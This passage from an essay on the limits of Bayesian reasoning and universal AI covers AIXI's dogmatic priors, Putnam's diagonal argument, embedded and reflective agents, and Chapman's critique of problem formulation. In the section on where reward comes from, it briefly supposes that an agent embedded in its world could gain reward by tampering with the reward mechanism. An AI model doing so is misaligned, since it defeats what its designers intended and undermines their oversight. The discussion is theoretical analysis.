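Still, the reply works fairly well for prediction. A predictor that starts with a bad language gets evidence of its mistakes because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

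### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

Hutter once hoped that the guarantees for prediction would carry over to agents. If they did, he wrote in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, AIXI would be a "universal (parameterless) model" of an optimal agent. Six years later, he and Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the guarantees don't carry over. They described their results as entirely negative.

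Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable way of behaving, such as always pulling lever A. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the agent first does anything else. The new prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

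where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal.

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative odds. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent remains 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it expects an average reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099, from disobeying, so it obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. If lever A gives a reward of 0.5, the agent will never try lever B, even if B would give 1 every time.

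With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the constant between the two languages is small, because an interpreter for the ordinary language takes only about 7 bits in the dogmatic one. This would add at most seven mistakes for a predictor, but the agent can lose half of its possible reward forever.

AIXI with this prior learns to predict the results of its own behaviour accurately, but not the results of the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter give the example of a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the dogma is a rule that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and does worse than guessing by coin toss. An agent that maximized only its next reward would be free to break the rule, since no later punishment could deter it.

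Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes AIXI indifferent. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and will live for $m$ steps. The prior is based on a programming language in which every program begins with $m$ arbitrary bits, and a 1 in place $k$ swaps the effects of the two actions at step $k$. All $2^m$ patterns of swaps have equal weight, so at every step both actions are equally likely to have any given effect, and every way of behaving is optimal. They call this language unnatural because even its shortest program has more than $m$ bits.

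### What remains of the Legg-Hutter measure

The Legg-Hutter measure uses the same weights, so it has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built with one language can get almost the lowest possible score when measured with another. They also prove that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of language.

In one example, 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment where the first action leads permanently to heaven (maximum reward) or hell (zero reward). Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and its later actions can change that score by at most 0.001.

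Every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments, so AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish it from any other policy. Suppose policy A does better than a foolish policy B in one environment. The two must act differently at some first point. Another computable environment leads to that point, then gives reward forever after B's action and none after A's. A does worse than B there, so B is still Pareto optimal.

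For any fixed language, AIXI has the highest score and the measure ranks all other agents. But a different language can reverse the ranking, so Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

The obvious remedy is to find a natural programming language. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by supposing that languages simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and calculating each language's long-run share. He found that no stable set of shares exists. Hutter had earlier suggested requiring short interpreters to and from a reference language, but someone must still choose that language. A language with a simple dogma built in might also pass this test, since expressing the dogma takes few extra bits.

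Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, as an agent called BayesExp does. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the language, but it must sometimes try things it believes will very probably be disastrous. The guarantee also doesn't rule out falling into an inescapable trap, because an agent in one is already doing as well as anyone could from there.

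As a specification, AIXI's equation hardly rules anything out unless the programming language is fixed. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable agent, some choice of language makes AIXI do almost exactly as well, or as badly, in every environment. Nobody would deliberately build AIXI with a language designed to make it expect bad outcomes, and an ordinary programming language would probably do much less harm. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and they suggest training an approximate predictor on as much data from interesting sources as people can collect. That is sensible advice, but someone then has to decide which sources are interesting.

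### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a cleverest possible learning machine cannot exist. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam thought such a formula should eventually detect any pattern that a program can generate. He thought it should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it as a method. He proved that no formula can meet both requirements.

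Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first bit is 1.
2. If the answer is more than one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Show the predictor the sequence so far, ask about the next bit, and apply the same rule.
4. Go on like this for ever.

The predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence. But the sequence is computable, because a program can print it by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit whose predicted probability is at most one half.

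For example, Laplace proposed that after $n$ trials with $k$ successes, the probability of another success is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Treating a 1 as a success, the rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The rule then gives 2/3, so the next bit is 0. The following probabilities are 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, which produces 101010..., a simple alternating pattern. A predictor improved to recognise alternating sequences would still be computable, so the same steps would produce a sequence that defeats it.

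One of Putnam's examples was a law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. He held that scientists could establish such a law if it were true, so a formula meant to capture their reasoning should be able to as well. Carnap answered that no physicist would take the law seriously, and that it was hardly worth requiring a formula to learn such patterns.

Putnam also thought that scientists could avoid this problem even though formulas can't. Scientists can consider hypotheses in the order people propose them and use the first that fits the data. This procedure will settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody eventually proposes. But Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and others, points out that the procedure depends on a supply of proposals. No program can generate a supply that is certain to include every computable hypothesis, so a method that includes such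 a supply isn't computable. If the proposals come from outside the method, a Bayesian can use them too, and will also converge on the truth if it is among them. People have an advantage here only if their inventiveness is uncomputable, and nobody has shown that it is.

### Whether Solomonoff's method escapes

Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. Its defenders can still hope that it is close enough to computable to count as a method.

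Their case rests on a class of rules that Leonid Levin defined around 1970. A computer can approximate the probabilities these rules assign from below, with estimates that only ever rise. Some of the programs behind them run for ever without printing another bit. This blocks the diagonal argument, because nobody can do the opposite of an answer that never comes. The universal prior $M$ belongs to this class and includes every other member $\nu$ with some positive weight $w$. It follows that, for any data $x$,

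$$-\log_2 M(x)\le -\log_2 \nu(x)+\log_2\frac1w.$$

The comparison uses a standard penalty for bad predictions, which is one bit when a method gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 and two bits when it gives 1/4. If Solomonoff's method assigns a rival in its class a weight of 1/1,024, its total penalty is never more than 10 bits above the rival's, on any data. If the class contained every possible learning method, Solomonoff's would do nearly as well as any of them, and Putnam would be wrong that there can be no cleverest possible learner.

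Sterkenburg finds the flaw in the step from probabilities to predictions. The probability that the next bit after $x$ is 1 is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. Estimates of both numbers rise, but their ratio can fall. If the estimate of $M(x1)$ rises from 0.10 to 0.12 while the estimate of $M(x)$ rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

He then uses a version of Putnam's argument to prove that no other way of calculating the predictions avoids this problem. Suppose a computer could approximate the predictions themselves from below. It could try longer and longer runs of 1s until it found one after which the method gives another 1 a probability above one half. Such a run must exist, because the method learns the sequence of all 1s. The computer writes that run, then a 0, and starts looking for the next such run. By repeating this forever, it prints a computable sequence in which the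 method keeps favouring a 1 just before a 0. But the method learns every computable sequence, so no computer can approximate its predictions from below.

A computer can therefore only produce estimates that eventually settle on the predictions, and it can't tell when they have settled. We could count every method of this kind as a learning method, but Putnam's original construction then applies to that larger class, and to every larger class of the same sort. Someone who needs a prediction today also has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program determines the stopping point, the program and the calculation together form a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it.

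Many defenders would be content to call Solomonoff's method a gold standard that real methods should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this standard gives almost no guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of language. He thinks the only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather people study which assumptions a learning method makes and where they hold.

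This is a strong objection to using the method as a guide to design, but it doesn't show that the definition is vague, since a number can be exactly defined even if nobody can compute it. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, then each of us also fails to learn some computable sequence. People are still general reasoners, so general intelligence shouldn't require learning every computable pattern.

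In general, the sequence that defeats a predictor comes from a program that contains a copy of that predictor. Such programs may be rare in nature, but an opponent might run one. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who could run an exact copy of the other's strategy would win every round, unless that strategy used chance.

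### An agent outside its world

AIXI is poorly suited to a world that contains agents like itself, because none of its hypotheses includes AIXI or another agent of the same kind. Its hypotheses are limited to environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's choices.

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. AIXI's equation assumes that the agent will always choose by the same rule, whatever happens in the world. AIXI can consider the hypothesis that rewards stop after an anvil falls on a certain computer, but not the hypothesis that the anvil will change how it makes decisions.

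AIXI's learning guarantees also fail when two AIXI agents interact. The guarantees require the agent's prior to give some weight to the true environment, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Here each agent's environment includes the other agent, and its prior gives that environment no weight.

Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why with two players who are unsure of each other's strategy. Suppose Ann works out her best strategy, and it isn't on Bob's list of strategies she might use. Adding it changes Bob's beliefs, so his own best strategy may change to one that may be missing from Ann's list. When she adds that strategy, her best strategy may change too. The players need lists that already contain the best strategies for players who use those lists.

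Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and observations together. It therefore treats its own past actions as the output of some program and tries to predict its actions as well as its observations.

Wyeth and Hutter analyze this idea in perhaps the simplest environment that responds to an agent. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns this whatever actions the agent takes, because "copy the last action" is one of its hypotheses and never makes a mistake. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never comes to reliably assign high probability to the next reward copying the action. Those sequences are uncomputable, and only an adversary who knows the predictor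 could choose them.

The problem comes from programs that print the history and then run forever without printing anything more. They count towards the probability of the history but not towards that of either next digit. For example, the predictor might give the correct digit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong digit 0.001. Programs that have stalled account for the remaining 0.399. Normalising means dividing each digit's probability by the sum of the two, which here gives the correct digit 0.6/0.601, or 99.8%. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

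Nobody knows whether this failure would ever occur, because Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never choose the sequences that defeat its predictor. The process that produces those actions is harder to compute than any of the agent's hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about what the actions would be and considered the worst case instead.

### Putting the agent on its own list

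Reflective oracles, the imaginary devices in Kim and Lee's proof, are a more promising repair. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced them in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle.

A reflective oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the probability in a query exactly equals $p$. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to randomize. A sensible player of matching pennies chooses at random for much the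 same reason.

Researchers have proved that such oracles exist mathematically. If AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that can use one, AIXI is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain AIXI and equally powerful agents. Because one such oracle is limit computable, a program could approximate this version of AIXI more closely the longer it ran. Wyeth and Hutter regard the agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how the agent would handle self-improvement.

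Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about which policy it is following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) summarises the main result: under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI if it explores enough.

One of those assumptions is that an optimal policy is among the policies the agent considers. The original work didn't show how to satisfy this assumption, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* does, using reflective oracles. Self-AIXI also assumes at the start that its policy and its environment are independent, so it can't learn anything about other agents from what it learns about itself, even if they are exact copies of it.

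"Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence", which a team mostly at Google published in November 2025, drops that assumption. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates a whole universe, including the agent's actions. Shorter programs get more weight, which favours universes whose inhabitants resemble each other. If describing an agent takes a million bits, describing it and an unrelated agent of the same complexity takes about two million, but describing it and a copy takes only slightly more than one million.

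This changes how the agents behave. Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In classical game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. An agent of the new kind treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. It expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agent should base its choice on that kind of evidence.

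The mathematical core is a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that averages over programs that can query it for its predictions. This definition is circular, so the main task was to prove that some predictor satisfies it. Agents that use such a predictor have a universe containing themselves among their hypotheses, and their predictions converge on the truth. In games between them, each agent eventually plays a strategy that is nearly optimal given its own beliefs.

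The inductor has limitations that reflective oracles don't. All agents must share one prior, and each can consult the inductor only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Their prior still depends on a choice of language. The agents may also have accurate predictions of what they actually do without knowing what would have happened if they had acted differently. Leike and Hutter say that dogmatic priors can trap Bayesian agents very generally if the prior can be adjusted freely. Putting an agent inside its world doesn't obviously prevent this.

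These repairs answer much of the complaint that AIXI can't represent itself by giving the agent a device that no computer can provide. None of them specifies what goals the agent should have.

### Where the reward comes from

In AIXI's equation, the agent receives its reward as a number from outside in every cycle. It may not know at first what earns this reward, but it never has to determine whether the reward is worth having.

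Leike and Hutter describe an agent they call AIXI's twin sister, which tries to get as little reward as possible. Replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one agent into the other. This agent predicts and plans as well as AIXI, and minimizing reward is exactly as hard as maximizing it. Yet it gets the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score, which is far too low if intelligence is skill in prediction and planning. If intelligence also includes pursuing the right things, the theory leaves out how anyone decides what those are.

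AIXI leaves the goal open, and a defender could argue that a general theory should. Shannon's perfect chess player also had to be told what counts as winning, and this did not make it a worse chess player. The defence works for chess, where the rules define winning, but it is weaker for an agent that is part of its world, because whatever delivers the reward is then part of the world too. Such an agent might get more reward by tampering with that mechanism than by doing what its designers intended, and nothing in AIXI's equation discourages this.

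AIXI seems to specify only the part of an agent that learns and plans once somebody has supplied a language, a horizon and a reward. Supplying these is a substantial task. To define a reward, for example, the owner of a failing business would have to decide whether saving it means keeping the staff, paying the creditors or keeping the family name, and may only find out which matters most after trying to do all three.

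## Choosing the problem, its vocabulary and its hypotheses

The owner of a failing business must do more than decide what to aim for before a formula can help. Bayes' rule needs a list of hypotheses, a way to recognise evidence, and a probability for that evidence under each hypothesis. Decision theory also needs a list of possible actions. In "How to think real good", Chapman points out that Bayesians take all of this as given, and that the rest is arithmetic.

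In the example of the blood test, John did one multiplication. Doctors had already decided that his disease was one condition and not three, found something in the blood that goes with it, and counted the test's errors on people whose diagnosis they knew.

### Grains of sand

Chapman uses the search for the cause of manic depression to argue that researchers can't consider every hypothesis, as a Bayesian might advise in case the truth is one of those left out. For every grain of sand in the universe, there is a hypothesis that this grain is the sole cause. Chapman's other candidates include variations in how often the letter "t" appears in Austrian government documents. Nobody could rule out all these hypotheses one at a time, and researchers never think of them.

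A Bayesian can reply by grouping all the grains into a single hypothesis, "some grain of sand is responsible", and giving it a probability of one in a trillion. This works only for someone who already knows that grains of sand are all alike for this purpose and that sand has nothing to do with mood. As Chapman says, neither fact is logically necessary. People know them because they understand a good deal about the world, and they use that understanding before they assign any probabilities.

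Categories can also be too coarse or too fine. Chapman doubts that anyone will explain manic depression purely in terms of emotions, because a word like "sadness" probably covers several things that the explanation needs to separate. Describing patients by the voltage across the membrane of every neuron would be too fine, because almost all of the billions of distinctions it makes are irrelevant. A good vocabulary makes the distinctions that the solution uses and few others. Nobody can be sure which distinctions those are before finding the solution, so Chapman recommends working through specific cases and going back and forth between stating the problem and trying to solve it.

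### Describing a molecule

In the early 1990s Chapman worked with a team that was trying to predict which molecules would make good drugs. A drug works by fitting into a slot in a protein, but often nobody knew the shape of the slot. The team knew how well each molecule in a collection fitted, and wanted a statistical method that would predict the fit of molecules nobody had made.

Chemists usually describe a molecule by its atoms and the bonds between them. This description doesn't capture the molecule's shape, which mainly determines whether it fits, and methods based on the description predicted badly. An academic group had tried to capture shape by dividing space into small cubes and recording whether each cube was inside the molecule, but its predictions were barely better. A box 40 cubes wide in each direction gives 64,000 inputs, and with perhaps a hundred molecules, a statistical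 method will find plenty of patterns that are due to chance. Most of the cubes are also well outside the molecule or deep inside it, where they carry no information about the surface.

Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead chose fixed reference points and recorded the distance from each one to the nearest part of the molecule's surface. Every number now described the surface, and the method worked very well. A perfectly consistent Bayesian who had only the chemists' description would probably have kept predicting badly, because no hypothesis stated in terms of bonds was much good.

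Programs can do some of this work. Around 1990 Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling built a learning program that received occasional rewards and many sensory inputs, most of them irrelevant. It used Student's t-test, a standard test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, to find which inputs were relevant to its rewards, and it ignored the rest. It solved problems that earlier methods couldn't handle. So relevance is partly a statistical question. But the program chose among inputs that people had given it, while Jain had to think of a measurement that nobody was using.

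### A planning problem and its replacement

Chapman's essay calls the robot planning problem NP-complete, which loosely summarizes his 1985 results. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) describes each action by what must be true before it and what it makes true or false. With actions this simple, a program can quickly check whether a given fact will hold at a given point in a plan, even if the order of some steps is left open. Chapman proved that this check becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) if actions can have side effects or effects that depend on the situation. He also proved that planning in general is undecidable, because a planning problem can encode any computer program.

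Real actions often have side effects. If a robot carries a block into the next room, a second block sitting on top of it goes too. Or suppose that three blocks are to go on top of a fourth, which has room for only two. Any two of the moves are compatible, so a program that compares moves only in pairs will miss the conflict. It has to check larger sets of moves, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of moves. Chapman's planner did not allow such cases, which, he admitted, made it almost useless in the real world.

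Four years later, Chapman (1989) described a different approach in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Matthew Ginsberg had argued that a machine couldn't rely on a rule that gives the right action for every situation, because the rule would be far too large. His example was stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman answered with a program, written in a day, that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 possible arrangements. The part that decides what to do is a circuit of only 152 logic gates.

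The circuit controls a few markers that it can place on an image of the scene. It works roughly like this:

1. Put a marker on the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
2. Find another block with the same letter and mark it.
3. Move a third marker up to the top of whatever is piled on that block, and put the pile on the table one block at a time.
4. Add the cleared block to the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block and repeat, stopping when there is nothing there.

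The program never records which blocks are in the pile, because it treats all piles in the same way. Most of the differences between the 10^56 arrangements therefore make no difference to what it does. (Chapman named the program Blockhead, though it is nearly the opposite of Ned Block's enormous lookup table.)

The program solves a different problem from the old one, since it doesn't try to use as few moves as possible. It also reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of having to see them. Chapman described similar limits in a more ambitious program, which *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes as carrying out complex activity without an explicit model of the world. That program worked in only one domain and didn't improve with practice. People had worked out which distinctions mattered and built them into both programs. The programs are good evidence that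 changing the formulation of a problem can achieve more than using a more powerful method, but they don't show how a machine could find the new formulation itself.

### What bears on what

Chapman linked his planning results to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Someone who uses logic to describe what a robot's actions change must also state what those actions don't change, such as that painting a block doesn't move it. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, this could take nearly 100,000 statements. Chapman's planner avoided these statements by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists, which is why it couldn't deal with side effects. Logicians have since found compact ways to state what stays the same, and many of them consider the technical problem largely solved.

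A related difficulty is that nobody can list everything an action depends on. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can go on adding conditions. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Planning Agents* that plans fail much more often because the planner's beliefs are incomplete than because they are false.

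Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that the frame problem was a symptom of a deeper problem. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that anything a person knows may bear on any question they want to answer. For example, he wrote that botany in principle constrains astronomy, and it has since done so. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a sudden rise in carbon-14 in Japanese cedar rings from around the year 775, and most researchers now attribute the rise to an enormous burst of particles from the Sun. Yet nobody can check every fact they know against every question. People somehow find the few relevant facts without examining the rest, and Fodor thought that cognitive science had no idea how.

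He also showed that the sensible assumption that most facts stay the same when someone acts depends on vocabulary. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so he could turn every particle in the universe into a fridgeon by switching on the fridge. The assumption is safe only for people who have already kept words like "fridgeon" out of their description of the world.

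Bayesians have an exact definition of relevance. Evidence is relevant to a hypothesis if learning it would change the hypothesis's probability. By this definition, the cedar rings are relevant to the history of the Sun. The definition sets a standard for relevance but doesn't explain how to find relevant facts. Someone with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to test, and some facts matter only in combination with others.

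### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave Bayesian decision theory its standard modern form, didn't think anyone could apply it to everything at once. He wrote that the proverb "look before you leap", taken to its limit, would require people to consider every possible policy for the rest of their lives, in full detail, and choose one now. He thought this was ridiculous, and added that people can't even plan a picnic that way. He meant his theory for "small worlds", limited sets of possibilities that someone has picked out for a particular decision.

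One of his examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Suppose that a six-egg omelette is worth 10, a five-egg omelette is worth 8, a ruined one is worth nothing, and washing a saucer costs 0.5. If $p$ is the chance that the egg is rotten, the expected utilities are

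$$\text{bowl: } 10(1-p),\qquad \text{saucer: } 9.5-2p,\qquad \text{throw away: } 8.$$

The cook should use the bowl if $p$ is below about 6%, the saucer if it is between 6% and 75%, and the bin if it is higher. A more experienced cook would first put the egg in a glass of water, because old eggs float. The calculation doesn't include that option, and nothing in it shows that an option is missing.

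Savage wrote that he couldn't give criteria for choosing a small world, and he suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience for which nobody could state complete rules. A strong Bayesian can say that a good small world approximates a calculation over the whole world. That may be true, but nobody can do the larger calculation to check how close it comes.

In *Why Not Bayes*, John Norton draws the more radical conclusion that no single logic of induction applies everywhere. He argues that any such logic must assume more about the world than logical consistency, so it applies only where the facts match its assumptions. He admires Bayesian methods once somebody has supplied a well-defined set of possibilities with probabilities, but he calls supplying them a formidable hurdle. In one of his examples, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen asks why there is anything at all. Only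 one possible world has nothing in it and infinitely many have something, so if all are about equally likely, the probability of there being nothing is zero. Someone who instead starts with two possibilities, "something" and "nothing", could give each a probability of one half.

Norton thinks van Inwagen's conclusion is a fallacy because no facts justify using probabilities here. A Bayesian might answer that the mistake lies in the equal weights, not in the use of probability. This is a reasonable defence, much like the usual answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. But the Bayesian then has to get the weights from somewhere else, and the axioms don't supply them.

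### A missing hypothesis

Suppose the owner of the failing business has two explanations for a strange pattern in the accounts. Explanation A gives the pattern a probability of 0.01, and explanation B gives it 0.001. If A and B start equally likely and are the only candidates, A ends up with a probability of 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. The owner may now feel fairly sure of A, even though the pattern would be very surprising if A were true.

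A more careful owner might add a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the catch-all starts at 10%, leaving 45% each for A and B. The result depends on how probable the data are under the catch-all. If that probability is 0.2, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0045 for A, 0.00045 for B and 0.02 for the catch-all. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the middle column of the table. The last column repeats the calculation with 0.01 instead of 0.2.

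| Hypothesis | Before the data | After, if the catch-all gives the data 0.2 | After, if the catch-all gives the data 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 18.0% | 75.6% |
| B | 45% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 80.2% | 16.8% |

Probability theory supplies neither the 10% nor the 0.2. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought the second kind of number was hopeless because, he wrote, we would have to predict the future history of science to say how probable the evidence is if the truth is something nobody has thought of. He suggested that scientists only compare the hypotheses they have. In the example, A remains ten times as probable as B whatever numbers we give the catch-all. That is useful for choosing between A and B, but an owner about to spend the last of the money on fixing A needs to know whether A's probability is closer to 18% or 76%.

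Leaving out the catch-all amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which can make someone nearly certain of a false hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will often differ by 100 or so, which makes the odds about 4 × 10^17 to 1 in favour of one of the two wrong hypotheses. If the tossing continues long enough, the person will become just as certain of the other one.

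### When a new possibility comes to mind

In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxin caused mania, and he injected guinea pigs with urine from manic patients. He also wanted to test uric acid, which doesn't dissolve easily, so he used its lithium salt. The animals became strangely calm. He then gave lithium to manic patients and reported in 1949 that they had improved greatly. Lithium is still a standard treatment, though the toxin theory was wrong. Cade wasn't considering lithium as a treatment when he began, so he could not have found it by updating the probabilities of his initial hypotheses.

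Bayes' rule specifies how people should change their beliefs when they learn whether something they had considered is true. It doesn't cover how their beliefs should change when they first think of a possibility. For this, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, in which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If A and B were the only possibilities, with A ten times as likely as B, and a new one takes half of the total probability, A gets about 45% and B about 5%.

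Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that this isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, a woman tells her partner she will be working late, but the partner sees her enter their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. The affair now seems less likely compared with the possibility that they are just good friends, even though the partner had considered both possibilities from the start.

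A numerical example shows why the ratio changes. Suppose the partner initially gave an affair a 1% chance. The probability of a secret visit is 0.5 if there is an affair, but the partner puts it at only 0.001 if there isn't, because no innocent reason comes to mind. The probability of an affair after the visit is then 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00099), or 83%. Thinking of the party raises the 0.001 to, say, 0.01, and the probability of an affair falls to 34%. The new idea has changed how well the hypothesis that there is no affair explains the evidence, so there is no good reason to keep the old ratio.

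Steele and Stefánsson conclude that when people become aware of new possibilities, there is no clear boundary between their old commitments and their new ones, so there is no general rule for changing their commitments as little as possible. A defender of the law view could correctly reply that an ideal reasoner has thought of everything and never needs such a rule, but this doesn't help the partner, who can't predict which beliefs the next new idea will disturb.

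### Checking a model

People often start looking for a new hypothesis because they notice that the old ones don't fit. Statisticians can notice this through model checking, which Gelman and Shalizi place outside Bayesian updating. After fitting a model, a statistician uses it to simulate many datasets and compares them with the real data. If the real data differ considerably from the simulated data in a way that matters, the statistician changes the model.

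Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in a row and then tails 50 times in a row. A statistician has spread belief over every possible bias of the coin but has assumed that the tosses are independent. Under that assumption the order of the results does not matter, so the statistician updates as for any other series of 50 heads and 50 tails and becomes fairly confident that the coin is close to fair. But simulated tosses of a fair coin switch between heads and tails about 50 times in 100 tosses, and the real series switched once. Comparing the two shows that the independence assumption is wrong, which no amount of updating within the model could have revealed.

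Strong Bayesians can reply that the statistician should have included models with dependent tosses from the start, and that the check is a rough substitute for updating over this larger set. Updating would have favoured the right models if someone had written them down. But the check works before anyone has thought of an alternative, which is the situation Gelman and Shalizi describe.

Model checking has drawbacks too. The statistician has to decide which features to compare, and comparing enough of them will turn up something odd in any data. Checks also depend on data that the model could have produced but didn't. Many Bayesians object to this dependence in classical statistics, and Yudkowsky's example of the two medical researchers was meant to discredit it. A statistician who accepts both model checking and Bayesian updating combines two methods whose principles conflict, which fits the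 toolbox view better than the law view.

Gelman got some of this from Jaynes. In his blog post *Popper and Jaynes* (2013), he writes that Jaynes's approach suited his own way of doing science, and that we can see inference as a way to sharpen a model's implications so that we can check the model better.

### Whether probability theory extends logic

Chapman also argues on Meaningness that probability theory cannot express many hypotheses. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Predicate logic can also describe objects and their relations within a statement, using "for all" and "there exists". In predicate logic, "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" imply "Socrates is mortal". Propositional logic can't make this inference because it treats the three as separate statements. Cox's theorem covers only propositional logic, and Chapman thinks Jaynes misunderstood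 this when he called probability theory the unique set of rules for inference of any kind.

In Chapman's main example, biologists believe that every vertebrate has exactly one father, and then DNA tests suggest that Arthur and Harold are both fathers of Edward. This should make the biologists less sure of their generalisation, but Chapman says that reasoning from the specific case to the general statement is outside probability theory. He adds that nobody has a general theory for freely mixing probabilities and quantifiers, as in the probability that every member of a species has a 0.4 probability of being dangerous.

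A reply called *Probability Does Extend Logic* treats the DNA case as an ordinary comparison of two models, one in which every vertebrate has a single father and one in which some have two. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the first model. If the first model is true, only laboratory errors produce a result like this, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the second model is true, the probability is 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of the second model, so the odds for the first fall to 10 to 1. The reply seems right that probability theory can handle this case.

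The general method is to give probabilities to whole possible worlds. Suppose that Arthur alone is Edward's father with probability 0.6, Harold alone with 0.3, both with 0.01, and neither with 0.09. The statement "at least one of these two is Edward's father" is expressed in logic with "there exists". Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true, 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.91. Logicians extended this method to predicate logic in general in the 1960s. Abolafia responds directly to Chapman's challenge in *Bayesian Inference On 1st Order Logic*.

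Infinite worlds are more awkward. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who has seen $m$ black ravens and no others gives the next $n$ ravens a probability of

$$\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

of all being black. After a million black ravens, the probability that the next million are black is about one half. As $n$ grows, the probability falls towards zero, so someone using this rule can never give any credence at all to the law that every raven in an infinite series is black. Carnap's system had the same problem. A Bayesian can avoid it by giving the law itself some probability at the start, but has to think of the law to do so.

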